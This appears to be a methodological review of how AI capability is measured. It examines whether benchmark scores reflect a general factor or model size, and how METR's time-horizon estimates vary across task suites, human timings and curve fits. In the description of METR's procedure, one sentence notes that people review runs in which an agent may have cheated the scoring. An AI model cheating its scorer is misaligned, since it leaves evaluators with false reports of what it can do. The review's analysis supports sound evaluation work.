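With both changes, the dominant factor disappeared. The three largest factors now accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The first loaded on simple tasks such as counting objects, and the second on tasks such as detecting sarcasm or judging causes. The third loaded on tasks that require keeping track of many steps, and the models that could do these were mostly the largest. Kearns concludes that the general factor was illusory.

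Kearns's own results don't support that conclusion very well. When Kearns converted the scores but left size out, the three largest factors had 41%, 37% and 14%, almost exactly the same as with size included. The conversion had split the dominant factor, and adding size barely changed the split. Adding size did improve two standard indices that reward fit and penalise complexity, but three other measures of fit got slightly worse.

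Kearns also removed the effect of model size from each task's scores before calculating the correlations. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34. So most of the agreement between tasks remained after accounting for model size.

The best evidence comes from a prediction test. Kearns left out each of the 19 tasks in turn and estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the 80% of models that scored lowest on the omitted task to estimate how scores on it depended on those capabilities, and predicted the scores of the top 20% from that relationship. The average squared error was 1.16 with the structured capabilities model, 1.47 with principal components and 3.56 with model size alone.

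The gap between the first two is not statistically significant (p = 0.64). The structured model won on 12 of the 19 tasks, and a result at least that good would occur by chance about 18% of the time. Roughly 70% of its average advantage came from one task about ordering events in time. The large error from size alone is more informative. If the capabilities estimated from benchmark scores reflected little more than size, size should have predicted the missing scores about as well as those capabilities did.

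A defender of Kearns could reply that parameter count is a crude measure of scale, since a small recent model may have had more and better training than a large old one. Release date should capture some of this difference. When Krakauer removed a linear trend in release date from the scores of 19 models, the share of variance explained by the first component fell from 90% to 77%, so most of the common pattern remained after this adjustment too.

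Model size and general ability also need not be competing explanations for correlated benchmark scores, since a large model may have a general ability as a result of its size. Suppose we tested all the children in a primary school on reading and arithmetic. The scores would correlate partly because older children do better at both. The older children really would be better at reading and arithmetic, but the effect of age would make the correlation poor evidence that the two are a single skill.

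In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) interpret size in roughly this way, concluding that increasing it improves general capability across domains. They analysed more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard with a bifactor model, in which each question depends on a general factor and a factor specific to its benchmark. After they controlled for who had submitted a model and how its developers had tuned it, the general factor rose steadily with size. Most benchmark-specific factors barely changed with size, though the one for MMLU-Pro, which they treat as a test of knowledge, also rose.

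Size explains roughly a quarter to a half of the general factor in the three studies that measured this, so Kearns's description of the factor as "largely a proxy" for size is too strong. Kearns is still right that studies of language models should account for size.

### A general factor without a general ability

Even a general factor unrelated to model size would not have to be a single ability. Krakauer distinguishes statistical *g*, just the pattern of correlations, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that causes them. Psychologists have known since 1916 that statistical *g* can exist without psychological *g*.

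The argument comes from Godfrey Thomson. Imagine that models have 100 small skills that are completely independent of one another, and that each benchmark depends equally on 60 of them, chosen at random. Any two benchmarks will have about 36 skills in common, so their scores will correlate at about 36/60 = 0.6. With ten such benchmarks, the first principal component explains

$$\frac{1 + 9 \times 0.6}{10} = 64\%$$

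of the variance, close to what Ilić and Gignac found in their 591 models. An analyst would see a strong general factor, although no general ability exists and no single skill affects every benchmark.

Mutualist theories explain the same pattern by proposing that skills help each other develop. If learning to read makes it easier to learn history, and history gives practice in reading, the two will become correlated even if they began as separate abilities. Krakauer adds explanations that apply only to AI. Models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything. Developers also know which benchmarks people will use and work to raise all the scores together.

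Factor analysis can't show which of these explanations is right, because they predict similar correlations. Changing one ability and checking whether the others change too would help. Hardy and colleagues' data hint at what this might show, though they come from comparisons between models rather than an experiment. Models that used a chat template, a fixed format for conversations that usually goes with training to follow instructions, did much better on the part of the score specific to IFEval, an instruction-following test. They did worse on the part specific to MuSR, a story-reasoning test, though that effect was less consistent. A single ability could not produce these opposite effects, so something besides the general factor must influence the scores.

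Krakauer looks for specialised abilities in another way, by removing the first component and examining the correlations that remain between the five benchmarks. Seven of the ten were negative, with an average of −0.24, and Krakauer takes this as a sign that models specialise underneath the general factor. But when five benchmarks load about equally on the first component, as these did, removing it forces the remaining correlations to average about −0.25 whatever the data, so the average is not evidence of specialisation. Two benchmarks of hard problems, MATH and GPQA, kept a positive correlation, which might still be meaningful, but it is hard to be sure with only 19 models.

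### Does the same structure appear again?

If factors are real features of models, they should turn up again with different models and different tests. Researchers who have two analyses of the same benchmarks can compare the loadings with Tucker's congruence coefficient. For loadings $x_1, x_2, \dots$ in one analysis and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ in the other, it is

$$\varphi = \frac{\sum x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum x_i^2 \sum y_i^2}},$$

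where 1 means that the loadings are proportional.

High congruence coefficients are easy to get when all the loadings are positive. If four benchmarks load 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on a factor in one study, and 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in another, the order is reversed but the coefficient is still 0.96. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) found the same weakness when it tested language models as stand-ins for people in surveys. On a questionnaire about engagement at work, the average congruence was 0.859, but chance alone would give 0.764. Ten of the 37 models did no better than chance.

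Maimon and colleagues used congruence and a related measure, the angle between two sets of factors. Leaving out a random 30% of their models turned the factors by less than 14 degrees, and leaving out one task turned them by at most 2.4 degrees. These are useful checks that a few models or one odd task did not create the result, but they are weak as replications because each rerun kept at least 70% of the models and nearly all the tasks. Switching to principal component analysis on the same data changed the results far more. Most components after the first bore little resemblance to the factors, with congruence as low as 0.29.

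Krakauer compared models from different periods. After Krakauer removed the first component, MATH and GPQA correlated at 0.92 among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but at only 0.13 among those from April to September 2024. The general factor also seemed to weaken. Its share of the variance on four benchmarks fell from 92% in the first period to 80% in the second and 64% among later models. But these groups had eight, seven and four models, respectively. Krakauer admits that the results are provisional, and they can't show whether the structure changed or the samples were too small to detect it.

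Confirmatory factor analysis is a stricter test because researchers must say in advance which benchmarks depend on which factors. Kearns reports that Ilić and Gignac tried to apply a well-known theory of human intelligence to language models, with separate abilities such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge. They could not get an acceptable fit, so the structure of the models' abilities did not match the human one on that set of benchmarks.

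Hardy and colleagues compared six factor structures on the leaderboard's six benchmarks, including one general factor alone, six unrelated factors, and several combinations. The most flexible structure fitted the correlations best but was much worse at predicting held-out answers. It gave a correct answer a higher predicted chance of success than an incorrect one 77% of the time, compared with 95% for the simpler bifactor model that Hardy and colleagues preferred. The flexible structures could still fit well even after they randomly shuffled the questions among the benchmarks, so a good fit is weak evidence that the six benchmarks correspond to six distinct abilities.

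Predicting scores on a benchmark left out of the analysis is a still harder test. According to Kearns, Ruan and colleagues did this in 2024 and found that components from seven benchmarks predicted performance on more complex tasks better than training compute or parameter count did. They also fitted their predictions to weaker models and extrapolated to stronger ones. This is good evidence that benchmark scores contain information that carries over to other tasks. It is weaker evidence for particular factors, because principal components and Kearns's quite different factors predicted the missing tasks about equally well.

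Krakauer cites a 2004 study of people in which separately constructed sets of intelligence tests gave general factors that correlated above 0.95. To do the same for AI, researchers would extract a general factor from each of two suites with no benchmarks in common and check whether the two factors ranked the same models alike. None of the studies in the table did this. The models would also need to be similar in size and date, so that differences in either could not explain the agreement.

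Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests for language models. Models had to complete visual patterns, search boxes for hidden tokens, and sort cards by a rule that changed without warning. Across ten models, the combined score correlated at 0.86 with an average of 11 ordinary benchmarks. This suggests that the general factor extends to tasks quite different from those that define it. The image version of the pattern test was an exception. It barely correlated with the benchmark average (0.09) but correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another test of abstract patterns, though across only six models.

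New "general" factors in narrower subjects may also just reflect general capability. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports a single creativity factor that explains 81.5% of the variance among 83 models in six domains. To test for this, it removed the effect of fluid reasoning, and the factor still explained 76.8%. Reasoning, as measured there, is therefore not the whole explanation. But a measure of reasoning captures general capability imperfectly, so some of what remains could still be general capability rather than creativity.

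### Subject against scoring format

Factors can also come from how benchmarks ask and mark their questions. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) applied Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod approach to language models, using two personality questionnaires. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted it to 56 capability and safety benchmarks. They ran 53 models on all of them and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias. They dropped eight benchmarks that were saturated or sensitive to answer format.

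AI models' rankings on two reasoning benchmarks agreed about as well as their rankings on a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark. Desai and colleagues then looked at individual questions, comparing two statistical models for each pair of benchmarks, one with a single shared ability and one with a separate ability for each benchmark. Using separate abilities improved predictions by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks and by 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. By this measure, two reasoning benchmarks differ from each other at least as much as a reasoning benchmark differs from a knowledge benchmark. The pattern was similar for AI models released before and after October 2024.

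Desai and colleagues compared the effects of a shared concept and a shared scoring format on a smaller set of benchmarks covering reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests. The formats were multiple choice, free answers marked by exact match, and free answers marked by an AI judge. Sharing either a concept or a format made rankings more alike, but the effect of format was twice as large (0.275 against 0.138). When they combined the two formats without an AI judge into one category, the effect of format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared.

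Campbell and Fiske's design needs every trait measured by every method, and existing benchmarks do not cover every combination. If most refusal benchmarks use an AI judge and most reasoning benchmarks do not, it is hard to separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the subject. One benchmark in the study, SGBench, avoids this problem because it has a multiple-choice version that tests refusal. Its ranking of the models was closer to those of other multiple-choice benchmarks than to those of refusal benchmarks with an AI judge.

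BBQ, a popular test of social bias, includes questions such as which of two people who go to the gym together is strong, where the right answer is that nobody can tell. A model can get this wrong because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other tests of bias.

The method can still find a distinction when there is one. Models that did well on benchmarks of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on benchmarks that test whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones. Treating the two as separate abilities improved the predictions by 0.062, the most for any pair of concepts. No such distinction appeared between reasoning and knowledge, but Desai and colleagues did not first remove the general factor, which could have masked a small difference.

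## Time horizons estimated on different task suites

Unlike rankings and latent factors, time horizons have a natural unit, so estimates from different task suites can agree on the length of the horizon as well as its growth rate. METR introduced the measure in 2025, and its estimates can now be compared with those from several other task suites.

### From human timings to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled METR's first task suite, 170 tasks in all, from three sets. The 66 shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person no more than 30 seconds. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours. One of them, writing a script to convert data from one format to another, takes a person just under an hour. The other seven are eight-hour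 machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench.

METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks and timed them. They had about five years of experience on average, and they generally had the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. They spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Failed attempts don't count, although only 286 of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no human timing.

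Kwa and colleagues then ran each AI agent about eight times on every task. Each run counts as a success or a failure, and on tasks with graded scores, success means reaching a threshold that represents human performance. METR now does six runs per task, and people review any run in which the agent may have cheated the scoring.

The next step is to fit a curve to each agent's results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

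Here $t$ is how long the task takes people, $h$ is the agent's horizon, and $\beta$ is a slope that sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The fitted $h$ and $\beta$ are the values that best match the agent's successes and failures. This is the item response formula again, so $h$ is the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success, but a task's difficulty is based on how long people took rather than on which models failed it. The average slope on METR's suite is roughly 0.6. An agent with that slope and a two-hour horizon should succeed on 77% of half-hour tasks, 65% of one-hour tasks and 14% of 16-hour tasks.

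Finally, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the best models' horizons against their release dates and fitted a straight line. GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and o3 (2025) had one of about 110 minutes. The line gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

The horizon of any one model is less certain than the trend across models. Two tasks that take people an hour can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI model, so a suite whose hour-long tasks are easy for AI models will lengthen every model's horizon. These errors largely cancel when we compare models with each other, which is why Kwa and colleagues trust the trend's slope more than individual models' horizons. They also found that the 80% horizon (the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time) is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, but its doubling time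 of 204 days is nearly the same.

That comparison reuses METR's runs and human times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fits a new curve to METR's tasks, but it reuses the same data, so estimates from other tasks are a better test.

### Finding human times for other benchmarks

Few benchmarks record how long their tasks take people. SWE-bench Verified has estimates, so Kwa and colleagues tried their method on it. The benchmark shares no tasks or human timings with METR's suite. Annotators for OpenAI estimated how long each fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code, but nobody timed engineers making the fixes.

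METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, extended the comparison to other subjects. METR ran almost no new experiments, instead choosing nine existing benchmarks with published scores and gathering human completion times from whatever sources it could find. For OSWorld, in which an agent operates a computer through its screen, it took the lengths of human demonstrations and divided them by 0.72, because people succeeded on only 72% of the tasks. For MATH, a set of competition problems, METR researcher Thomas Kwa built an app and timed himself answering questions.

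Estimating times for AIME, the mathematics exam, took more guesswork. Students have 180 minutes for 15 questions. METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, which implies a range of about 5 to 24 minutes. It then adjusted for the chance that a very good student would answer correctly, which it put at 98% for the first question and 10% for the last. If METR divided by this chance, as it did for OSWorld, a 24-minute final question would count as a four-hour task, which is longer than the whole exam.

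These sources are crude, but they are independent of METR's paid timings and mostly of each other, so a mistake about AIME would not affect OSWorld. However, METR applied the same formula to these benchmarks as to its own suite. Where a benchmark published only a total score, METR also assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own tasks, because estimating both the horizon and the slope requires separate scores for easy and hard tasks.

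This assumption affects both the horizon and the doubling time. Suppose every task in a benchmark takes a person 30 minutes, and the best score rises from 50% to 80% in a year.

| Slope | Horizon at the start | Horizon at the end | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 30 min | 149 min | 158 days |
| 1.2 | 30 min | 67 min | 316 days |

An analyst who assumed a slope of 0.6 when the true slope was 1.2 would get a final horizon more than twice as long as it should be and a doubling time half as long as it should be. METR found an error in this direction on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-competition problems. The true slope there is much steeper than 0.6, and when METR used only total scores, the estimated horizon grew too fast. On METR's own suite, the same shortcut usually gave horizons within 25% of the full method's, but that was an easy test because 0.6 is the right average slope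 there.

METR concluded that a time horizon might not make sense for video questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its score would fall to 50% only on videos longer than about 1,000 minutes, or 17 hours. But a person with a video player can skip most of a long video, and a question about it may need only a few moments of footage, so this result doesn't mean that the model can do 17 hours of human work. METR also tried counting only the relevant parts of each video, on a benchmark called CG-Bench, and still found no clear relationship between length and difficulty.

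METR therefore left out benchmarks where most models had a slope below 0.25, which means that doubling a task's length raises the odds of failure by less than 28%. Excluding benchmarks can make results look more consistent than they are, but this rule uses the slope rather than the horizon or its growth, so it doesn't directly select for agreement. METR also reported which benchmarks it had dropped. It noted that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of real freelance programming jobs, o1's success had no significant relation to how much a job paid. Price was therefore not a good measure of difficulty there, though human time may still be one for software tasks.

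### Agreement in rate

Different suites are most likely to agree on doubling times, because these don't depend on the unit of measurement. The table includes two later versions of METR's suite, Time Horizon 1.1 (January 2026) and TH2 (November 2026).

| Tasks | Shared with METR's first suite | Doubling time | First suite, similar period |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | none | about 70 days | 143 days |
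| Mathematics, science and programming benchmarks | none | 2 to 6 months | about 4 months |
| Computer use (OSWorld, WebArena) | none | similar | about 4 months |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | none | about 20 months | about 4 months |
| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2023 | 155 of 228 tasks | 131 days | 165 days |
| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2024 | 155 of 228 tasks | 89 days | 109 days |
| TH2 | not independent | about 3.6 months | |

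METR found no subject in which time horizons clearly grew slower than exponentially. This result was not guaranteed, since a model's success on science questions does not have to follow its success on software. But the doubling times ranged from two to six months, which is a large difference in growth rate. A horizon that doubles every two months grows 64-fold in a year, compared with fourfold for one that doubles every six months.

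On SWE-bench Verified, the horizon grew about twice as fast as on METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues think the annotators may have caused this by underestimating how long the easiest tasks take more than they did for the others. Underestimating every task by the same factor would not change the doubling time. But suppose a weak model can do tasks that take METR's contractors 20 minutes and a strong model can do tasks that take them 80. The horizon has doubled twice. If the annotators put the longer tasks at the correct 80 minutes but the shorter ones at 5, the horizon will seem to have doubled four times, and the estimated doubling time will be half as long.

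That would be enough to reduce 143 days to about 70. The explanation is plausible, and METR had some evidence for it, since its contractors took longer on the easiest tasks than the annotators had estimated. Leaked answers could have had the same effect if newer models had seen more of them. Both trends also come from few models. METR's trend included only seven frontier models from 2024 and early 2025, and Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in the trend for that period.

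Gaps in the published scores can distort the estimated growth rate too. The earliest result on LiveCodeBench's leaderboard is for Claude 3 Haiku, though the larger Claude 3 Opus would probably have done much better. Starting from a weak model makes later progress look faster.

Self-driving is the main exception, at roughly 0.6 doublings a year. METR used a different method for it, since the time a car drives between failures is already a measure of how long it can work unaided. It is also the only row that tracks a different kind of AI system. The other rows mostly follow the same language models from the same few companies, released on the same dates, so anything that improves those models generally will raise all their horizons together. Their agreement is good evidence that rapid growth is not peculiar to METR's tasks, but weaker evidence that a single capability is growing. Correlated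 benchmark scores are weaker evidence of a single capability for the same reason.

METR also warns that its comparison may leave out subjects in which models are improving slowly, because developers tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon, and tasks that are easy to score are also easy to train on. The benchmarks barely cover management and nursing, which METR lists as the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

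METR compared its own suites more directly when it released Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 that had problems, and kept 155. It revised 53 of those 155, changing the human time estimates for 26, so 129 kept their old estimates. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, or about 26% more doublings per year.

The new estimate is just inside the old one's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because the interval shows how much the estimate might vary with a completely new set of tasks, and two-thirds of the tasks in the new suite came from the old one. With so much overlap, the two doubling times should have been closer together.

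The doubling time estimated over the whole period since 2019 was 196 days on both task suites. They agree partly because METR reused its earlier estimates for the oldest models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, instead of testing them again. For the newer models, METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different mix of difficulties, so the two suites measure slightly different things. It admits it had no strict rule for choosing tasks.

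METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the new tasks as more open-ended and much longer than those in the original suite. The update also included tasks that depend on judgment, where models did worse. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the doubling time as roughly 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which is between the 89 and 131 days of Time Horizon 1.1. The trend could have broken once METR had enough long tasks to measure the strongest models, but it continued.

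For language models on tasks that software can score, most estimates of the time horizon's doubling time since about 2023 fall between two and six months. The range is narrower across METR's successive suites, at about three to five and a half months, but those suites share tasks, staff and methods. Estimates from the different suites all show fast, roughly exponential growth, but they vary too much to establish a single rate.

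### Agreement in value

Comparing METR's first two suites is the simplest way to test whether time horizons agree in value, because both suites consist of software tasks and their horizons are in the same unit. METR reports both horizons, in minutes, for these seven models.

| Model | First suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
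| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The seven models rank in the same order on both suites. Each model's two horizons are mostly within about 50% of each other, which is good agreement given how wide the confidence intervals are. GPT-5's interval on the new suite runs from 117 to 480 minutes. METR had earlier lowered its first estimate for o3 from 110 minutes to 94.

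However, the estimated horizons of both GPT-4 models fell, while those of all the newer models rose. Changing the tasks therefore altered the ratios between the models' horizons, and with them the estimated growth rate, rather than scaling every horizon by the same proportion. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as that of the November 2023 GPT-4 on the first suite and 59 times as long on the second. The two models came out about 640 days apart, so the horizon doubled every 159 days between them by the first suite and every 109 days by the second.

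METR also switched the software that runs the agents, and tested five models on the old tasks with both systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, while GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 to 6.0. Some of these differences came from random variation between runs. On the new tasks, three models had almost the same horizons with both systems. For example, o3's were 116 and 119 minutes. METR concluded that the software explained only a small part of the changes in the table.

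Agreement across subjects is much weaker. In the July 2025 study, the best models had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes or more on science questions, mathematics and software. Their horizons on computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. The OSWorld developers found that inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures they examined, which might account for much of the gap on OSWorld. Inaccurate clicks might not explain the short horizons on WebArena, where agents can read a web page's underlying structure.

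Horizons in different subjects are different quantities, so this disagreement doesn't show that any of the measurements is wrong. A model can have a long horizon in mathematics and a short one in using a mouse, whereas Perrin's methods had to agree because they all measured the same constant, Avogadro's number. The rough match between mathematics, science and software doesn't confirm METR's 100 minutes either, because nobody would have concluded that the software figure was wrong if the mathematics horizon had been 10 minutes.

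The match is also less surprising than it looks. With a slope of 0.6, a model that scores between 20% and 80% on tasks of one length has a horizon within a factor of five of that length. On two-minute tasks, a model would have to score 97% to get a horizon of two hours. People tend to use benchmarks on which current models score neither near 0% nor near 100%, so the estimated horizons depend partly on how long the tasks in popular benchmarks are. Many of the cross-domain estimates also fall outside the range of task lengths in the benchmark, where the result depends heavily on the shape of the curve.

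Human task times are not fully comparable across benchmarks. METR lengthened the OSWorld and AIME times to account for people's failures, but not the times for its own suite, because people often failed those tasks for reasons that don't apply to AI models. Dividing the HCAST and RE-Bench times by people's overall success rate on those tasks, about one half, would have roughly doubled them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 but the doubling time by less than 10%.

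The choice of whom to time matters even more. Kwa and colleagues found that, on a small set of real changes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A model with a one-hour horizon in contractor time would have a horizon of about 3 to 12 minutes in maintainer time. The agents' success rates matched what the contractors' times predicted and were worse than the maintainers' times predicted. Two careful evaluators could therefore get horizons ten times apart for the same model on the same tasks if one timed newcomers to the code and the other timed its maintainers.

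Time horizon estimates became less precise as models improved. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had human timings for only five of them, and the lengths of the rest are estimates. In early March 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the specific number literally. The lower bound is close to the estimate for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months before Opus 4.6, so results on the suite barely distinguished the two models.

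TH2's longer tasks allow a rough check on that part of the scale. Faisal, relying on reporting by The Information, writes that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. A year's growth would raise that to about 37 hours with a doubling time of 131 days, or 93 hours with 89 days. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra within that year, so a horizon of about 40 hours is consistent with a prediction based on Time Horizon 1.1. But the prediction covers a wide range, and an independent group would need to time people on its own week-long tasks to confirm the 40-hour figure.

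Companies' records of their own work are more independent, and they disagree strongly with METR-style horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data published by OpenAI and Google with METR-style 80% horizons estimated from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For matching models, the METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's figures for the frontier on 1 September 2026 imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

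With a slope of 0.6, a 50% horizon of 40 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about eight hours, still 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so the ECI conversion is not the main reason for the gap. A more likely reason is that an 80% horizon is very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. Real requests can be impossible or badly explained. If 15% fail for such reasons however short they are, the model must succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which makes its 80% horizon five times shorter. If 19% fail this way, the horizon becomes 32 times shorter, and if more than 20% do, the model can't reach 80% at any task length.

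So a modest share of hopeless requests could produce nearly the whole gap, even if the model is as good at long tasks as METR's suite suggests. The effect on a 50% horizon would be much smaller. If 19% of requests were hopeless, that horizon would be only about 1.7 times shorter. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. This is harder to explain by hopeless requests, because a constant share of them would shorten the horizon without slowing its growth. However, four months is a short period for measuring a trend, and the mix of requests may have changed as staff gave the models harder work.

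## Time horizons recalculated from the same data

METR publishes the outcomes of individual runs, so anyone can reanalyze the same tasks and human completion times with different statistics. If such analyses agree, a time horizon is a robust inference in Woodward's sense, though other tasks might still give a different horizon. The choice of statistics matters more than it used to because few tasks are long enough to test the strongest AI models, so estimates of their horizons depend more on the shape of the fitted curve.

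### How easy tasks affect long horizons

METR fits two numbers for each AI model, the horizon and the slope, so a model's results on one-minute tasks affect where its curve crosses 50%, even if it crosses at a task length of many hours. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents sometimes fail them. A few such failures make the best-fitting curve shallower, and for a strong model, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

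In March 2026 METR published a note by the statistician Alexander Barry on how much these choices matter. Barry altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model at the time, passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though it now passed more tasks. METR's software had also mistakenly penalised steep slopes, which made the curves too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

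Barry then tried eleven other ways of fitting the data, including a simple rolling average of success rates on tasks of similar length. For Opus 4.6, reasonable methods gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that differed by a factor of 2. Most other models' horizons varied less. Barry also left out one family of similar tasks at a time and tested how well each method predicted the results on it from the rest. METR's own curve with a single slope shared by all AI models predicted best.

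| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard curve | 11 h 59 min |
| One slope shared by all AI models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Standard curve, corrected for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Standard curve, private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min |

About 15% of the tasks are public, so developers could have trained on them. Leaving them out lowered Opus 4.6's time horizon by nearly five hours, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning problems from RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 seems to be unusually good at optimisation problems, and a handful of them can change a horizon substantially. A LessWrong writer, shash42, had made a similar complaint about METR's first suite in *How to game the METR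 plot*. Only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered for the leading models, so one or two extra successes noticeably changed their estimated horizons.

All the alternatives in the table lower the estimate, though they stay within METR's very wide confidence interval. They change the growth rate much less. GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes, so a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 means 7.7 doublings in the nearly three years between them. The noise-corrected horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes means 7.0 doublings, which makes the doubling time only 9% longer.

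### Replacing the straight line

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI models by the same amount. The statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian dropped this assumption in October 2026, using the 228 tasks of Time Horizon 1.1 and results from 26 AI models. Nguyen and Fithian write the chance $p_j(t)$ that AI model $j$ succeeds on a task of human length $t$ as

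$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t),$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the model's ability, $\beta$ is a slope shared by all the models, and $f$ converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR's $f$ is a straight line. Theirs is a monotone spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces that can level off but never goes down. They also fitted a fuller version in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty and tasks from the same family tend to resemble each other.

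The fitted $f$ is close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For AI models, METR's half-hour tasks are on average barely harder than its two-minute tasks. A small gain in ability is therefore enough to raise a model's horizon from 2 minutes to 30.

METR's plot shows an increase in time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 as the same vertical distance as an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours, but the two can require different gains in ability. As an invented example, suppose that each doubling of human time adds 0.2 units of difficulty inside the flat stretch and 1 unit above it. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, so the first increase requires 0.66 units of extra ability and the second requires 3.3. With a slope of 0.6, the first gain raises a model's success rate on three-minute tasks from 50% to 60%, and the second raises its success rate on half-hour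 tasks from 50% to 88%.

Gregory Lewis makes a more general version of this objection in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. To say that AI is improving exponentially, or that one release was a bigger leap than another, we need a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement. Lewis thinks no measure of AI capability provides one. Nguyen and Fithian's result is narrower, but it shows where on METR's scale the problem lies.

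The flat stretch also matters for converting difficulty back into time. *BRIDGE* (2026) fits a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time on METR's tasks, and uses it to estimate human times for benchmarks without exact timings, such as SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. If difficulty barely changes across tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, it is a poor guide to how long a task in that range takes.

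A flexible curve always fits the data it was made from at least as well as a straight line, so the important test is on data left out of the fit. Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results on each group from the other four. They scored the predictions in four ways, including the average squared gap between the predicted chance of success and the outcome, and weighted the tasks in three ways. Both versions of their model beat the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 combinations. This was a demanding comparison because the shared-slope curve had beaten METR's standard curve on 11 of the 12.

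Much of the improvement came from six models of roughly the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of their new horizons fall outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. The curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the spline changes earlier time horizons more than current ones.

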